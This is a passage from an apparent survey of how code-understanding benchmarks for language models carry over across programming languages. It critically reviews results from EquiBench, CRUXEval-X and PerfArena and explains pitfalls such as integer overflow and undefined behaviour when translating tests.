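| Model | Equivalent: C++ | Java | Python | Not equivalent: C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 83 | 84 | 80 | 83 | 89 | 93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59 | 62 | 66 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
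| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60 | 56 | 50 | 65 | 66 | 71 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 31 | 53 | 30 | 74 | 52 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 98 | 98 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Mistral 7B answered that almost every pair of programs was equivalent. It scored 51% on the two groups of Python pairs from *EquiBench*, about what guessing would score, since half the pairs are equivalent. Only separate scores for the equivalent and non-equivalent pairs show that it almost always gave the same answer.

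Adding a model's accuracies on the two kinds of pair and subtracting 100 measures how well it tells them apart. A perfect model scores 100, while a model that always gives the same answer scores 0, as does a coin toss on average. For the C++ pairs, the scores are 66 for o4-mini, 50 for GPT-OSS-20B, 25 for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, 5 for CodeLlama 13B, and 3 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Sun and colleagues call Qwen2.5-Coder 14B the most balanced model because it does about equally well on both kinds of pair. A coin toss would also be balanced in this sense, and they acknowledge that being the most balanced doesn't make the model the most accurate.

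In one passage, the researchers describe the Llama models as leaning towards "not equivalent", but in their results Llama 3.1 8B leans strongly towards "equivalent".

### Pairs in different languages

Comparing programs in different languages was no harder for o4-mini than comparing programs in the same language:

| Pairs | Equivalent (%) | Not equivalent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same language, average of 3 kinds | 82 | 88 |
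| Different languages, average of 3 and 6 kinds | 83 | 91 |

Sun and colleagues nevertheless list cross-language pairs among the inputs on which o4-mini consistently fails. In a smaller experiment, they collected 81 pairs that it had repeatedly got wrong, and 46 of these (57%) were cross-language. But 60% of all the pairs in that experiment were cross-language, so o4-mini did not fail on them more often than on the rest. This is probably because different people had written the programs even in the same-language pairs, so those programs already had little resemblance to each other. Some smaller models did worse across languages. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's accuracy on non-equivalent pairs fell from 67% when both programs were in the same language to 60% when they were not.

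o4-mini was less likely to call two Python programs equivalent than two C++ programs, even after allowing for difficulty, length and similarity. However, different people wrote the programs in each language and made different mistakes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the programs.

Problem difficulty mattered much more. The contest problems are rated from A (easy) to G (expert). On A problems, o4-mini answered "yes" for 83.0% of the equivalent pairs and 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs, a difference of 77.5 points. On G problems, the figures were 54.2% and 33.3%, a difference of 20.9 points. o4-mini was also somewhat more likely to answer "yes" when the two programs had similar structure, even after the researchers controlled for whether they were equivalent.

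### Eighty-one failures

For the smaller experiment, Sun and colleagues took 60 problems, or 900 pairs, and ran o4-mini three times on each. On 162 pairs (18%), its three answers did not all agree. If p is the chance of a "yes" on a given pair, the chance that three independent runs disagree is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

and the chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p), or two thirds as much. Two runs of the same model would therefore disagree on about 12% of the pairs. Anyone comparing o4-mini with another model on these pairs should expect some disagreements from randomness alone.

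The 81 failures are pairs that o4-mini got wrong in at least two of the three runs. (One summary in the paper lists them as a subset of the 162 unstable pairs, which would leave out any pair it got wrong all three times.) A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning fixed nine of them. The researchers read the other 72 and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Missed a detail of how the code runs | 21 |
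| Misunderstood the language or a built-in function | 11 |
| Recognised a similar method and stopped checking | 11 |
| Misunderstood the property that decides equivalence | 6 |
| Lacked mathematical or other specialist knowledge | 5 |
| Misunderstood what "equivalent" means | 1 |
| The model was right and the label was wrong | 17 |

In one case of a missed detail, both programs looked for a number's divisors, but only one divided the number by each factor it found, which exposed further factors. In another pair, o4-mini misread a built-in search function that may return any matching position when a list contains duplicates.

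The 17 wrong labels affect how to read the main results. In 13 cases, the problem had several correct answers, so two passing programs could print different ones. In the other four, o4-mini had found a real difference in behaviour. All 17 must be pairs labelled equivalent that o4-mini called different. The 81 repeated failures included 35 such pairs, so o4-mini was right about roughly half of those 35. At least 4.7% of the 360 pairs labelled equivalent were therefore mislabelled, and nobody checked the labels that o4-mini agreed with. Its scores of 80% to 84% on equivalent pairs are probably a few points too low, and part of its apparent caution comes from the wrong labels.

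The researchers also gave the 81 pairs to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both models matched the label on 19 pairs, only Opus did on 17, only Gemini did on 12, and neither did on 24. These add up to 72, so they appear to leave out the nine pairs that the new prompt had fixed. Opus matched 36 labels in total and Gemini 31, but 17 of the labels were wrong, so a perfect model would have matched only 55. The 24 pairs on which no model matched the label may therefore include many that all three models got right. These results can't be used to rank the three models, because the researchers chose pairs that o4-mini had failed and didn't test the other two on the pairs it had got right.

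### One program translated into 19 languages

A tester can isolate the effect of the programming language by translating the same program into other languages. *CRUXEval-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) did this with the 800 Python functions of CRUXEval, much as other researchers later translated the mathematics templates into new human languages.

A C++ or Java function has to state what types of value it accepts, but a Python function doesn't. The first step was therefore to work out the types from the test values and write the first line of each new function. Fixed rules then converted the test cases, and language models translated the body of the function. If the translation failed its test when run, a model used the error message to try to repair the code.

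GPT-3.5 Turbo first produced 658 working functions in Ruby but only 95 in D. After more attempts and repairs, every language had at least 629, but only 333 functions worked in all of them. GPT-4o raised this to 462, and the researchers fixed another 38 by hand to reach 500. This selection favours functions that do not depend on any language's peculiarities. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that programs translated from Python cannot test how well a model handles features that Python lacks.

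They tested 24 models, all now long out of date. These are some of the results for output prediction, in percent:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | C++ | Java | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 51.2 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 38.2 | 46.8 |
| Phi-3 14B | 42.4 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 24.6 |

GPT-4o, the best model, scored between 70.8% and 77.6% in all 19 languages, while some weaker models lost 13 points or more in one language. Part of that loss may come from mistakes in writing the answer rather than in following the code. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 13.6 points lower in Java than in Python when it had to give the output, but higher in Java (55.4% against 51.6%) when it had to find an input that leads to a given output. A model may reach the right value and still write it in the wrong form, such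 as a Python-style list in a Racket program, which the test counts as an error.

Two small models, phi-1 and phi-1.5, had seen only Python and English in training. Phi-1.5 got 128 of the 500 Python outputs right, and of those 128 it also got 79 right in PHP and 51 in Racket. For example, one function sorts a list and returns the first three items. Given 5, 8, 1, 3, 0, the model correctly answered 0, 1, 3 in Python and PHP, but in Racket it answered 5, 8, 1, as if the program had not sorted the list. Xu and colleagues take the PHP results as evidence that the model can generalise to languages it has never seen. However, in about 40% of the 128 cases the output could be taken directly from the input, which requires little understanding of any language.

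To compare languages, the researchers listed all the models' results in each language and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. JavaScript and TypeScript were the most alike, with a similarity of 0.91 for output prediction, as expected given that TypeScript is JavaScript with types added. The average was 0.79, and Racket, whose syntax is very different, was the least like the others. The lists are less alike than these scores suggest, because two unrelated lists in which half the answers are right would score about 0.5, not 0. Strong models and easy questions also raise the scores in every language.

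Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on Python programs and raised its scores by an average of 3.11 points across 17 languages, but the gains were very uneven. The model gained 20 points in Ruby (from 28.88% to 48.88%), about 11 in C++, and only 2 to 3 in PHP, C#, Bash and Rust. The other 11 languages must have gained only about 1 point on average. Ruby was not unusually hard for most models in 2024, so the low starting score may have come from badly formatted answers that the training happened to fix.

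### Writing the same program in seven languages

In the most recent study, *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to solve 99 problems from the website LeetCode in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript. Each model wrote one program per problem and language, and LeetCode's own tests accepted or rejected it.

| Result for one model on one problem | Number | Share (%) |
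|---|---|---|
| Accepted in every language | 1,148 | 89.2 |
| Accepted in some languages only | 133 | 10.3 |
| Rejected in every language | 6 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,287 | 100 |

Rua and colleagues conclude that a model usually solves a problem in every language or in none. The table supports only the first part of that claim. In 133 of the 139 combinations where a model failed in at least one language, it succeeded in another. Those 133 cases contain about 247 rejected programs, so the model failed in just under two of the seven languages on average.

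With only one program per language, it isn't clear whether the language caused these failures. A model that had a 73% chance of solving a problem in any language would also fail in about two of the seven. The researchers also mention language-specific mistakes and programs that run out of time in slower languages as possible causes. Asking for several programs in each language would help separate these causes from chance.

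Agreement is also high because the problems were easy for these models, which solved 96.8% of them overall. On ten harder programs, only 77 of 130 combinations (59.2%) had the same result in every language. The LeetCode problems and many of their solutions are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

### What to rebuild for a new language

Much of a test can stay the same across languages. The metamorphic relation "same input, same output" doesn't depend on the language, and neither do measures such as accuracy, strict robustness and the negative flip rate. The inputs can also stay in a language-neutral file format. In Rua and colleagues' test files, all seven languages share one set of inputs and expected outputs. A small program in each language, called a harness, reads them, runs the solution and compares the results.

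The harness is new code and can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much of it for the speed measurements, and the researchers checked it with solutions that LeetCode had accepted and rejected. The rejected ones are needed because a harness that accepts everything would pass a check that used only correct solutions.

Languages differ in how they print lists and may differ in how they round the last digit of a decimal, so when comparing outputs the researchers ignored some differences in spacing and order and allowed small numerical errors. Such tolerance can hide real faults. Two programs that simulate the planets started Jupiter in slightly the wrong place. They passed the short test, but after 15 million steps their error exceeded the limit.

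For neighbouring inputs, the tester should run the translated function on every new input instead of copying the Python results, because a translation can pass its one test and still differ elsewhere. Julia, for instance, numbers positions in lists and strings from 1 instead of 0. A made-up function that joins the third letters of "plum", "fig" and "pear" should return "uga", but a Julia translation that kept Python's index of 2 would return "lie".

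Rewrites need the most checking. One of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's changes turns the Python condition `n % 2 == 0` into `not n % 2 == 0` and swaps the two branches. In C++, `not` is usually written as `!`, but `!n % 2 == 0` negates only `n`, so it is true for every number except 0. The same line doesn't compile in Java. Adding brackets, as in `!(n % 2 == 0)`, fixes it in both languages. Inserting useless code can also fail, because a loop whose condition is the constant `false` is a compile error in Java but valid in Python and C++.

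Running the original and the rewritten program would catch those mistakes quickly, but it may miss integer overflow. Binary search needs the midpoint between two positions, and there are two common ways to calculate it:

```python
mid = low + (high - low) // 2
mid = (low + high) // 2
```

In Python these are equal for all whole numbers, because Python's integers can be as large as memory allows. The usual integer type in C++ and Java holds values only up to 2,147,483,647. With low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 2,000,000,000, the sum is 3,500,000,000, which is too large for that type, although low, high and the midpoint all fit.

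| Language | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,750,000,000 | 1,750,000,000 |
| Java | 1,750,000,000 | −397,483,648 |
| C++ | 1,750,000,000 | undefined |

Replacing the first version with the second is therefore safe in Python and unsafe in C++. Tests with small numbers would show no difference. Even with large ones, a C++ program might print the right answer with one compiler and a wrong one with another, because the standard does not define the result in this case. If a language model predicted 1,750,000,000, a tester who trusted the second compiler would report a false positive. The relation needs the extra condition that low + high fits in the integer type. The tester can also use McKeeman's remedy and compile the program with a check on each arithmetic operation, which current C++ compilers offer as an option.

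The order in which arguments are evaluated can cause similar trouble. Suppose a program reads two numbers from a file and subtracts them with `subtract(read(), read())`. Python and Java always call the first `read()` first, so a rewrite that stores the two numbers in variables before subtracting them doesn't change the result. C++ lets the compiler choose the order. If the file contains 10 and 3, the original may return 7 or −7, while the rewritten version always returns 7.

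Errors also differ between languages. When the made-up function tried to read the fourth letter of "fig", Python raised an exception. Java does the same, but a C++ version that uses the standard string type and square brackets returns an invisible null character without an error. This input is therefore an ordinary input in the C++ test, although it belongs with the exceptions in the Python test. Reading the fifth letter in the C++ version is undefined behaviour, so the tester should discard that input because no answer to it would be right or wrong.
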